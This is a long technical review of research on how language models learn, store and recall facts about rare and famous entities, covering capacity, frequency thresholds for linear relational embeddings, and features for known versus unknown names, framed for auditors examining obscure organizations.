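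Fine-tuning does less damage to a model's recall of old facts when there is less new material. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that accuracy on old facts collapses and then recovers as fine-tuning continues. The collapse was shallower with 125 new people than with 500. In one type of model it nearly disappeared, and accuracy on old facts stayed above 90% with 125 or 250 new people. Someone who teaches a model a few facts about one organization might therefore not damage its other knowledge enough for an auditor to notice.

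A model may still partly retain a fact that it can no longer produce. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on one fact after another, then examined the facts for which the model no longer answered any test question correctly. Those it had learned from repeated statements still had about 69% of the log-probability they had gained in training. When the model failed, it usually answered with the newest fact instead. After training on varied examples, the model failed every test question for only three facts.

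This is evidence that some trace of a fact can remain even at Chang and colleagues' threshold, though the two experiments differ in setting and time span. It also gives auditors who have access to a model's probabilities a reason to measure the probability of a suspected statement directly, as well as ask the model questions.

### How much room a fact takes

A model also needs enough capacity to store the facts it learns. In Part 3.3 of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured that capacity in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing one of 200 equally likely cities takes $\log_2 200$, or about 7.64 bits.

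The researchers drew every fact about their invented people at random from fixed lists, so we can count exactly how many bits one biography contains. The table gives this count for a population of one million.

| Item | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date (12 months × 28 days × 200 years) | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
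| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Name | 1 million in use out of 160 million | 7.32 |
| Total | | 54.91 |

The biographies also mention the city where the person works, which adds no information because the employer determines it. The name adds information because the model has to learn which of the 160 million possible names belong to the million people in the population. This takes about $\log_2(160{,}000{,}000 / 1{,}000{,}000) \approx 7.3$ bits per person. Including the other attributes, a million biographies contain about 54.9 million bits.

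Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter. This held for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, both deep and shallow, and for several designs. With 100 exposures to each fact, models stored about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure here is one statement of the fact in any wording, so a model can have 1,000 exposures to a fact in a single pass through its training text.

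Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on text in which seven-eighths of the tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom a model was unlikely to encounter even once. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for those facts fell by up to a factor of 20. More exposures recovered most of the loss. Dividing the 54.9 million bits by the capacity in each condition gives the model size needed to store a million biographies.

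| Exposures per fact | Share of tokens about one-off people | Bits per parameter | Parameters for a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 2 | 27 million |
| 100 | none | 1 | 55 million |
| 1,000 | 7/8 | 0.77 | 71 million |
| 600 | 7/8 | 0.67 | 82 million |
| 300 | 7/8 | 0.33 | 165 million |
| 100 | 7/8 | 0.05 | 1.1 billion |

These estimates use the highest capacities measured, and a model that must get nearly every fact right needs to be slightly larger. The last row is the least certain because it assumes that the worst loss would be the same in a much larger model.

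At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the content of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. Current models are much larger, so lack of space is unlikely to be the main reason they fail on a rare fact. In the last row of the table, the model fails to learn facts it would easily have room for.

The kind of competing text matters as much as the amount. When the other seven-eighths of the tokens repeatedly described only 1,000 people, the model learned the useful facts with no loss. Repetitive articles about celebrities may therefore do little harm to a model's knowledge of a small firm, while the many other facts that appear only once or twice on the web may do a lot. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The researchers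 compare the marker to a web address such as Wikipedia's, from which a model could learn that the text after it is worth storing. A model might then learn more about an obscure organization from a few mentions on a reliable site than from many on poor ones.

### Frequent names win before facts do

A model learns which of two names is more common long before it learns much about the entities themselves. Chan and colleagues found this early preference for the more common name in the largest OLMo-2 model. They also trained their own models, with 163 million parameters, so that they could change the training text and see what caused the preference.

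These models trained on 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with a small number of sentences that correctly compared two countries or two people. At regular intervals, Chan and colleagues fitted a formula to predict which of two names the model would choose:

$$P(\text{first name}) = \sigma\left(b + w_f \log\frac{n_1}{n_2} + w_v \log\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of times the model has seen each name so far, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the true values, such as the areas of the two countries. As before, $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, and the constant $b$ captures a tendency to choose whichever name comes first or last. The researchers then removed one term at a time and checked how much worse the formula predicted the model's choices.

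The frequency term mattered most at first, peaking around step 200 and fading by step 1,000. The model then relied on position. It started using the true values after about 2,500 steps, but only if comparison sentences made up at least 0.1% of the text. With 0.01% or none, it relied on position until the end of training. With 1%, it switched directly from frequency to the true values.

To test whether uneven mentions cause the initial frequency phase, the researchers selected text that mentioned all the names about equally often. That phase became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when the comparison sentences were balanced as well. The model also learned the correct method earliest in that condition. Selecting text this way also changes its subject matter, for instance by removing articles about American politics, so frequency may not be the only cause.

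The order was largely the same in the OLMo-2 models, which trained on natural text. The 32-billion-parameter model began to compare countries by their true areas after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about 1 trillion. The two smaller models never did and kept using position instead.

Late in training, after the small models had learned the task, they were still more accurate when the correct answer was the more common name. An auditor should expect this bias in a model that nobody has tampered with. A model may tend to choose a large bank over a small one only because it has seen the large bank's name more often, so a test for favoritism should compare names of similar frequency.

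### Where counts fail to predict learning

Models trained on natural text forget some frequent facts and retain some rare ones. Gottesman and colleagues could observe this because the labels in their Wikipedia text showed which facts appeared at each training step. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on that text, tested it on PopQA every 20,000 steps and counted the facts on which its answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

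The model both learned and forgot frequent facts at higher rates than rare ones. It forgot 5.2% of the facts that had appeared in more than 1,000 passages since the last test, and learned 8% of those that had appeared in one to ten. Some of the extra forgetting is expected, because a model can forget only what it has learned, and it had learned more of the frequent facts. Some of the changes may also be noise, because a model that gives two answers similar probabilities can switch between them without having learned or forgotten anything.

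The model learned different kinds of facts at different times. It made the most progress on which country something is in from step 80,000 to step 100,000, but the most progress on people's religions from step 60,000 to step 80,000. A count of mentions over the whole of training cannot reflect this difference in timing.

The way a passage refers to an entity may also matter. Among facts that appeared in more than ten passages, those the model got right had a larger share of mentions that named both entities instead of using a description or pronoun. The difference was largest for facts in more than 1,000 passages. There was no difference for the rarest facts because every mention named both entities. Gottesman and colleagues did not test whether changing the wording changes accuracy, so the link may have another cause, such as simpler sentences.

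Earlier exposure to an entity may also affect how well a model learns new facts about it. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) continued pretraining three finished models on updated Wikipedia articles about 100 people and places, some frequent in the original pretraining text and some rare. After each pass through the articles, they asked the models ten questions about each entity and scored each answer by the share of the correct answer's words it contained. They counted an entity as learned if its average score was at least 60%.

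Frequent entities repeatedly rose above and fell below the 60% threshold as training continued. Most rare entities never reached it or stayed above it only briefly, and Mousavi and colleagues conclude that a model needs prior exposure to an entity to learn new facts about it. Meanwhile, the models became steadily better at predicting the text of the articles, which shows that text prediction is a poor indicator of the facts they can recall.

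But average scores rose by similar amounts for frequent and rare entities. At its best checkpoint, the OLMo model had gained 7 points on frequent entities, reaching 56%, and 9 points on rare ones, reaching 42%. The larger Llama model gained 3 points on both groups, and the smaller one gained 12 and 11. Rare entities started much lower, so a similar gain left most of them below the line. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rare entities remain harder to recall after the same training, but weak evidence that a model cannot learn new facts about them.

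## How often must a fact appear before it has a linear representation?

In the models researchers have tested, a relation such as "plays the instrument" reliably has a linear representation once the two names in each fact appear together in the training data about 1,000 to 4,000 times on average. But Kandpal and colleagues found that models can answer some questions about facts with only ten relevant training documents. So an auditor who finds no linear representation of a fact can't conclude that the model is unable to use it.

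### From "Miles Davis" to "trumpet"

The evidence on thresholds comes from linear relational embeddings (LREs), which *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) adapted from older work on neural networks. An LRE is a single formula for a whole relation, such as which instrument a musician plays. It takes the hidden state for a musician's name and estimates the hidden state from which the model would predict the instrument.

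In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which the model should complete with "trumpet", let $s$ be the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer. Let $o$ be the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in the final layer, which the model turns directly into probabilities for the next token. We can write everything the model computes in between as a function $F$:

$$o = F(s)$$

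$F$ is complicated, but over short distances almost any smooth function is close to linear. Suppose $s_1$ is the hidden state for Cat Stevens, for whom the model predicts "guitar". For hidden states near $s_1$,

$$F(s) \approx F(s_1) + J_1 (s - s_1)$$

Here $J_1$ is the Jacobian, a table with a row for each number in $o$ and a column for each number in $s$. Each entry is the rate at which its row's number in $o$ changes as its column's number in $s$ changes. Hernandez and colleagues mostly used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Its hidden states have 4,096 numbers each, so the Jacobian has about 16.8 million entries.

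The hidden state for Miles Davis may be far from the one for Cat Stevens, so a formula based on one musician would be unreliable. Hernandez and colleagues average over eight musicians:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \left( F(s_i) - J_i s_i \right)$$

$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

When they compute the Jacobian for one of the eight subjects, the prompt first lists the other seven with their instruments, so that the model is more likely to answer with an instrument. The averaged Jacobian underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another, and the constant $\beta$ corrects for this. In the four relations they checked, the true change was 2.5 to 4.3 times the estimate. They set $\beta$ to 2.25 for GPT-J.

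The researchers then test the map on musicians outside the eight. If the map's output for Miles Davis makes "trumpet" the most probable next token, and the full model also predicts "trumpet", the map and the model match on that subject. Faithfulness is the share of subjects on which they match.

To measure causality, the researchers run the map backward. If $o'$ is the final hidden state for Cat Stevens, the output for Miles Davis has to change by $o' - o$ for the model to predict "guitar". The map gives the change in the hidden state for "Miles Davis" that should produce this:

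$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger} (o' - o)$$

$W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$ that leaves out the directions in which $W$ has little effect, because an exact inverse would amplify the noise in them. The researchers add $\Delta s$ to $s$, run the remaining layers, and count the edit as a success if "guitar" is the most probable continuation. GPT-J continued the sentence with "trumpet in his band" before the edit and "guitar live with his band" after it.

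Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, including some about common sense and grammar. For 48% of them, the map matched the model on most subjects. Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, so a rough approximation of the model can still be good enough for editing it.

Such a linear map can also recover a fact that is missing from the model's output. In one test, the prompt repeated a false statement twice, after which GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time. Applying the map to the subject's hidden state ranked the true answer first 54% of the time. An auditor might use such a map to look for a concealed association, but only if the model represents that kind of association linearly.

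### How many co-occurrences it takes

Merullo and colleagues asked whether frequency explains why some relations have a good map and others don't. They fitted LREs for 25 factual relations in GPT-J and in the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models. They had OLMo's training batches in order, so they could count how many training sequences (stretches of text with a fixed number of tokens) had contained both "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" by a given point in training. They did this at eight checkpoints between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. For GPT-J, they counted co-occurrences in whole documents over the full training text.

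Causality correlated more closely with the co-occurrence count (0.82) than with mentions of either name alone. The model's accuracy correlated less closely with co-occurrence (0.74 for OLMo-7B).

Merullo and colleagues counted a relation as almost perfectly linear if its causality was above 0.9. Average causality exceeded that level for relations whose pairs co-occurred in the pretraining data at least about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The smallest model needed the most co-occurrences, but the researchers say that three models are too few to draw conclusions about the effect of model size.

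The thresholds held at every stage of training. If the pairs in a relation had co-occurred often enough by the first checkpoint, after only 2% of the training text, the relation very likely already had a good map. This is compatible with Chang and colleagues' finding that models forget facts whose mentions are too far apart. They estimated that the gain from a mention lasts for at least 70 billion tokens, and a thousand mentions spread over 2 trillion tokens are 2 billion tokens apart on average, so spacing would matter only for much rarer facts.

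A relation below the threshold may still have some linear structure. Merullo and colleagues write in their conclusion that frequencies below a certain threshold will not yield LREs, but elsewhere they say that LREs form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above it. The second statement fits their data better, since 44% of edits to the relation between stars and their constellations worked in OLMo-7B, even though that relation has an average count of only about 21.

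A fact with a high causality score can still be hard to override through the prompt. Gottesman and colleagues tried to override facts by stating a different answer in the prompt, and this was harder for facts whose entities co-occurred often. Frequent co-occurrence helps an auditor edit a hidden state, but it also seems to make the model less responsive to contrary text.

### Facts that models use without a good map

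The star relation is also the clearest case of a model recalling facts that this method captures poorly. With five worked examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but causality was only 44%. The relation between products and the companies that make them showed a similar gap. These two relations were exceptions. In the finished model, accuracy and causality differed by 11 percentage points or less on average.

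Rarity may not explain the gap in the star relation. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) studied the same data with a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. One of the stars is named "rho01 Cnc". "Cnc" is astronomers' abbreviation for the constellation Cancer, so a model could answer correctly from the name without having learned anything about the star. The abbreviation also stands for computerized numerical control, and the researchers found that the hidden state for this name mainly evoked words like "machining" and "manufacturing". Names like this could raise accuracy and lower causality regardless of how often the training text mentions the star.

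Company chief executives are a better example for an auditor interested in organizations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods Hernandez and colleagues tried matched the model on more than 6% of cases. Rohweder and colleagues found similar results in OLMo-3-7B, where faithfulness was 5% for chief executives and 7% for people's mothers and fathers, compared with 54% for company headquarters.

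Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from the number of possible answers. There are only a few dozen instruments, but a chief executive could have almost any name, and the model may need several layers to compute the right one. An auditor might therefore be able to read a firm's location with a linear map but not the name of its chief executive.

Rohweder and colleagues propose another explanation, that a map works well when the answer is something the subject is known for. They prompted the model with a name followed by "is known for". From the hidden state for the name, they measured how highly the model ranked the answer it gives to a specific question. For Miles Davis, we would expect "trumpet" to rank high and his mother's name to rank low. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, although the prompt gave no information about the relation.

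This explanation overlaps with frequency, because texts about a person tend to repeat what the person is known for. But the two can differ for a little-known company. If the few articles about it all describe the same product, the model might represent that product linearly but little else about the company.

Linear structure can also form before the model becomes accurate. At one point in training, the relation between foods and their countries of origin had a causality of 65% but an accuracy of only 42%, a gap that closed with further training.

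### Estimating training counts from the map

Causality rises with frequency, so Merullo and colleagues tried to use it to estimate how often a name appeared in the training text. If this worked, it could help auditors judge how obscure a possible principal is to a model whose training text is secret.

They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For each fact, its inputs were the faithfulness and causality measurements, the model's accuracy, and the log-probability of the correct answer. For "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", the forest would estimate how often "trumpet" appears in the training text. They tested it on relations they had not used to fit it.

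About 70% of the estimates for OLMo-7B were within a factor of ten of the true count, about 30 percentage points more than with a forest that used only accuracy and log-probability. The average error corresponds to a factor of about 8, compared with 67 without the measurements from the map. The most useful input by far was a strict version of causality, which counts an edit as successful only if the new answer becomes the most probable one.

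The forest was less accurate on a model it had not been fitted to. When the researchers fitted it to OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. When they fitted it to GPT-J and applied it to OLMo-7B, the figures were 49% and 41%. Its estimates of co-occurrence counts for OLMo-7B were hardly better than guessing the average, at 68% against 67%.

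Some of the individual errors were very large. These are estimates for GPT-J:

| Fact | Name counted | Estimate | True count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park is in Australia | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 | 1.2-fold |
| Prince William's mother | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 | 4.6-fold |
| Prince Harry's mother | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 | 207-fold |
| Arcturus is in Boötes | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 | 346-fold |

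The two princes have the same mother, so the correct count is the same for both, but one estimate is 44 times the other. Estimates for a single fact therefore seem too noisy for an auditor to rely on. The method can still do well on rare names, as it did for Caroline Bright, the mother of the actor Will Smith, estimating 59 mentions when the true number was 48.

The method also estimates how often a relation's object, rather than its subject, appears in the pretraining data. To use it on an obscure firm, an auditor would need facts with the firm as the object, such as the employer of a known person or the maker of a known product.

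### How far the thresholds apply to a single name

Merullo and colleagues' thresholds are averages over whole relations, so an auditor can't use them to determine how many mentions one firm needs. If one pair in a relation co-occurs 100,000 times and the other 99 pairs co-occur 10 times each, the average is about 1,010. This is just above the threshold for OLMo-7B, although all but one of the pairs are very rare.

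If a relation is frequent, a model might also represent it linearly for rare subjects. The linear map for "plays the instrument" is the same for every musician, so a model that learned it from famous musicians might apply it to an obscure trumpeter. To test this, researchers would have to compare rare and frequent subjects within one relation.

In a small comparison of this kind, Rohweder and colleagues chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B named both cities correctly. Nine of the countries came from the standard dataset, and the researchers added the other 13, which are rarer in text. The map gave the right capital for seven of the nine but only five of the 13, and it got the same numbers right for largest cities. Its errors included Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco, and Geneva for Switzerland.

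That result suggests rare subjects fit the map less well even when the model has learned the fact. But with so few countries, a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. These countries are also all well known compared with a regional construction company.

Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link with frequency across relations. In OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness correlated at 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with mentions of the object, but had no clear relationship with mentions of the subject (0.14). Merullo and colleagues had found the strongest link with co-occurrence. The two results are hard to compare because the first uses faithfulness and the second causality. Rohweder and colleagues also counted whole documents and searched only for exact names. Still, which count matters most is less certain than the 2025 results suggest.

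LREs are also usually scored on only the first token of the answer. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that this makes it impossible to tell "Bill Gates" from "Bill of Rights". When Rohweder and colleagues asked a model where 91 people had studied, its answer began with "University" for 54 of them, and a map can predict that token without containing anything about the person. High scores could be just as misleading for organizations whose names begin with "Bank of" or "National".

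An LRE is also only one kind of linear map, so a low score does not rule out others. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to reproduce the probabilities a model would give to a set of possible answers, and found linear structure that LREs had missed. They tested properties of sentences, such as tense and truthfulness, so it is unknown whether their method would also find more structure for rare people and firms.

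The link between frequency and linear structure is a correlation. Relations with few co-occurrences may also have more ambiguous names or more possible answers. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers would need to train models on texts that differ only in how often certain facts appear, which Merullo and colleagues considered too expensive. Chan and colleagues changed the frequencies of names in the training text of small models, but they measured the models' choices, not their hidden states. All three models with measured thresholds are also small by current standards.

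### Rare words and rare tokens

Earlier research on single words found that rare words can be easier to identify from their representations than common ones. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) studied BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. A word's hidden state in BERT varies with the sentence around it, and the researchers trained a probe to identify the word from one of these states. The probe was wrong 3% of the time for words that appeared 100 to 1,000 times in the training text, and 40% of the time for words that appeared more than 10 million times.

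Common words are harder to identify partly because they have more meanings and partly because their embeddings are more spread out across contexts. In a sample of 500 words, the radius of the cloud formed by a word's embeddings had a correlation of 0.63 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found a correlation of 0.62 for 39,621 words.

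These narrow clouds can make rare words look too similar. Researchers commonly measure the similarity of two hidden states by the cosine of the angle between them. Zhou and colleagues found that for words with small clouds, cosine similarity tends to be higher than human ratings of similarity. On a ten-point scale, "alcohol" and "chemistry" scored 5.8 by cosine and 3.6 by human ratings. The names of African countries had smaller clouds than those of North American countries, and BERT distinguished them less well from each other. An auditor who finds that a model represents two obscure firms similarly should therefore compare them with other firms of similar frequency before suspecting a connection.

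By another measure, rare words are more spread out. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that the vectors of rare words were farther from their nearest neighbors than those of common words. The paper suggests that this leaves "holes" in the space where meaning may be poorly defined. The two findings are compatible because one concerns how much a single word's vector varies between sentences and the other concerns its distance from the vectors of other words.

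In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses different parts of its network for rare and common tokens. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A circuit is a small set of connections between a model's components that is enough to carry out a task. Here the task was to copy a token from earlier in the text, so that after "A B C D" and some unrelated tokens, "A B C" should lead to "D". The researchers ran it separately with tokens from four frequency ranges.

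The circuits for different frequency ranges contained different connections but did the same thing. In the largest model, the circuits for the rarest of the four ranges contained 3.2% of all connections, compared with 2.5% for the most common range. Some connections appeared in the circuits for only one range. When the researchers added these to the core that all the circuits shared, accuracy on the other ranges improved 81% to 97% as much as on the range the connections came from. When they replaced hidden states from one range with those from another in the four larger models, the model's answer changed to match the replacement at least 94% of the time.

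Much of the difference between circuits came from noise in the extraction method. In the largest model, three circuits extracted for the same frequency range shared only 21% to 27% of their connections. If an auditor finds that a model uses somewhat different connections for a rare name than for a famous one, that alone is not a sign of tampering.

Circuits found with common tokens did not always work as well on rare ones. On a copying task, the largest model's circuits from the two rarer groups were 92.1% accurate on the two more common groups, but its circuits from the common groups were 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. On a grammar task, the difference was reversed in four of the five models, so its direction may depend on the task. Neither task requires the model to recall a fact about an entity, and the tokens in the copying task were ordinary lowercase words. No similar experiment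 has compared the circuits a model uses to recall facts about famous and little-known organizations.

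## How does a model tell a name it knows from one it does not?

Language models have some features that are active mostly on names they can recall facts about, and others that are active mostly on names they cannot. By adjusting these features, researchers have made a model refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player and invent an answer about a nonexistent one. But they found the features by comparing names at the two extremes of familiarity, and researchers have searched for single neurons tied to one entity only among famous names. There is much less evidence about lesser-known names, such as that of a regional construction company.

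### From a name to an answer

To continue "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to bring information about the company to the end of the prompt, where it predicts the next token. Each layer adds two vectors to a token's hidden state:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The vector $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from the feed-forward part. Because the layer adds these vectors, researchers can leave one out and see what changes.

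Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found that the early layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J turn a name into a description of the entity, which collects at the name's last token. They used about 1,200 prompts for each model. To read the description, they applied the model's output step to the hidden state at that token and got a ranking of all possible tokens. For "Joe Montana", the top of GPT-J's ranking included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. When they ranked tokens from the average of the name's token vectors before the first layer, only 4% of the top 50 did in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. Most of the added information came from the early feed-forward layers.

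The model then combines this description with the rest of the prompt. Information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt first. Later, attention heads (the units of a layer's attention part) copy the requested attribute from the name. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

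Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their results do not show where the process fails for a rare name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work proposing that the early feed-forward layers may add too little information about the entity, or that the upper layers may extract the wrong attribute. They also found that in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the attention heads that extract attributes attend much less to names the model has no facts about.

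A model can also fail to recognize a name if it does not connect it with the entity's other names. Sakata and colleagues asked Llama-2 7B when organizations were founded and where they had their headquarters, using several names for each organization. The most common answer made up 71% of the answers on average when the names were similar, but only 39% when they were very different. An auditor should therefore test a model with a firm's legal name, its trading name and any abbreviation.

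### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for SAE features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from those it can't. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, and asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They later repeated the work with Llama 3.1 8B.

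For each feature $j$, they computed the share of known names and the share of unknown names on which it was active at the name's last token. The difference is the separation score:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. For unknown-entity features, the researchers instead subtracted the known rate from the unknown rate. To find features that work for every type of entity, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and chose the top one. The best features were in the middle layers, with scores in Gemma 2 2B peaking around layer 9. The known-entity feature is active on "LeBron James", and the unknown-entity feature is active on the invented player "Wilson Brown", the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

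Ferrando and colleagues discarded every entity for which the model got exactly one attribute right. Many moderately rare entities probably fall into this group, so the scores do not show whether the features fade gradually as names get rarer or switch off at some threshold. They acknowledge that the labels also contain errors. A model may guess some attributes correctly, or it may fail on the listed ones but have learned others.

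As a check, they tested 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended:

| Model | Unknown-entity feature active | Known-entity feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models. But in Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the titles activated neither feature, so an auditor who checked only these two features would often learn nothing about a name. In Gemma 2 9B, more than a fifth of the titles activated the known-entity feature, perhaps because new songs often reuse old titles or common phrases.

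The features might reflect only how predictable a name's tokens are, since "LeBron" makes "James" likely. Ferrando and colleagues reject this explanation because the correlation between the features' activity and token probability was at most 0.067. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the known-entity feature of Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a feature that rare can have only a small correlation with anything measured over all tokens. If the feature were simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens it is active on are about 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. The evidence is stronger for the unknown-entity feature, which had a correlation of zero, although the tokens it is active on are somewhat less predictable than average. Comparing only the last tokens of names would be a better test.

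*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) treats familiarity as a matter of degree and proposes that if an internal familiarity score reflects exposure during training, it should rise steadily with the logarithm of an entity's popularity. A graded score would be more useful to an auditor than a label of "known" or "unknown", because it could show that one obscure firm scores higher than others with similar coverage. That firm would deserve a closer look, though it might only have appeared in more of the training text than the auditor assumed.

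### How familiarity affects refusal

To test whether the features affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction $d$ to the hidden state:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

In one experiment, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B received 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100% and made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the model's ability to write in that direction made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, and in Llama 3.1 8B the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals at all.

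These interventions are very strong, since the researchers chose values of $\alpha$ that made the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. Their effect can also be erratic. Without any change, Gemma 2 2B wrongly gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a real but obscure player. With $\alpha$ at 200 it responded that it lacked access to such information, and at 400 that it could not find a player of that name, but at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player.

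The direction seems to work partly by changing how much later attention heads attend to the name. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-entity direction lowered attention to the name more than a random feature did in nine of ten comparisons, and adding the known-entity direction raised it more in all ten. In Gemma 2 9B, the best unknown-entity feature beat a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, although the second-best did so in nine. The hidden state at a name the model treats as unfamiliar may therefore contain attributes that never reach the answer. If so, an auditor who probes the hidden state at the name could find an association that is missing from the model's answers.

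The SAEs for Gemma were trained on the base model, yet their features changed refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that chat training reuses a distinction the base model had already learned. Pretraining does little to encourage refusal, because it trains the model to continue text, and a sentence about an unknown athlete usually continues with the name of a sport.

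In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used circuit tracing, which follows how features activate or suppress one another on a particular prompt. In their account, the model refuses by default because "can't answer" features are active whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates known-entity features that suppress the refusal. The made-up name Michael Batkin does not activate those features, so Claude apologizes when asked which sport he plays. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) places this account in a wider review of how models decline to answer.

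When the Anthropic researchers strengthened the known-entity features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport. Unexpectedly, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse a question about Jordan. The researchers also needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Models also refuse for reasons other than unfamiliarity. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* separates refusals caused by missing knowledge from those caused by an ambiguous question or by safety training. A model's refusal to describe a private person could have any of these causes, so it is weak evidence of how familiar the name is.

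### Why models invent answers about half-familiar names

On the default-refusal account, a model is most likely to invent an answer when it recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. Some of the known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually led Claude to refuse. For a less well-known researcher, those features were inactive and Claude said it could not name a paper. A moderately rare name may therefore be more likely to produce an invented answer than a completely unfamiliar one. Ferrando and colleagues' labels exclude many of these moderately rare cases.

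Such errors are hard to detect inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes invented answers that come from learned associations with the subject from those that do not. The first kind produces hidden states that overlap with those of correct answers, because the model draws on real information about the subject in both cases. With Llama models, existing detectors rated a random invented answer of this kind as more suspicious than a random correct one only 48% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

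A feature that represents uncertainty about a particular answer can help a little to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Ferrando and colleagues found one in Gemma 2B that scored 0.73 at separating wrong answers from right ones. It is active at the end of the question, before the model responds. On ordinary web text, it is also active on phrases about undisclosed or unexplained things, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

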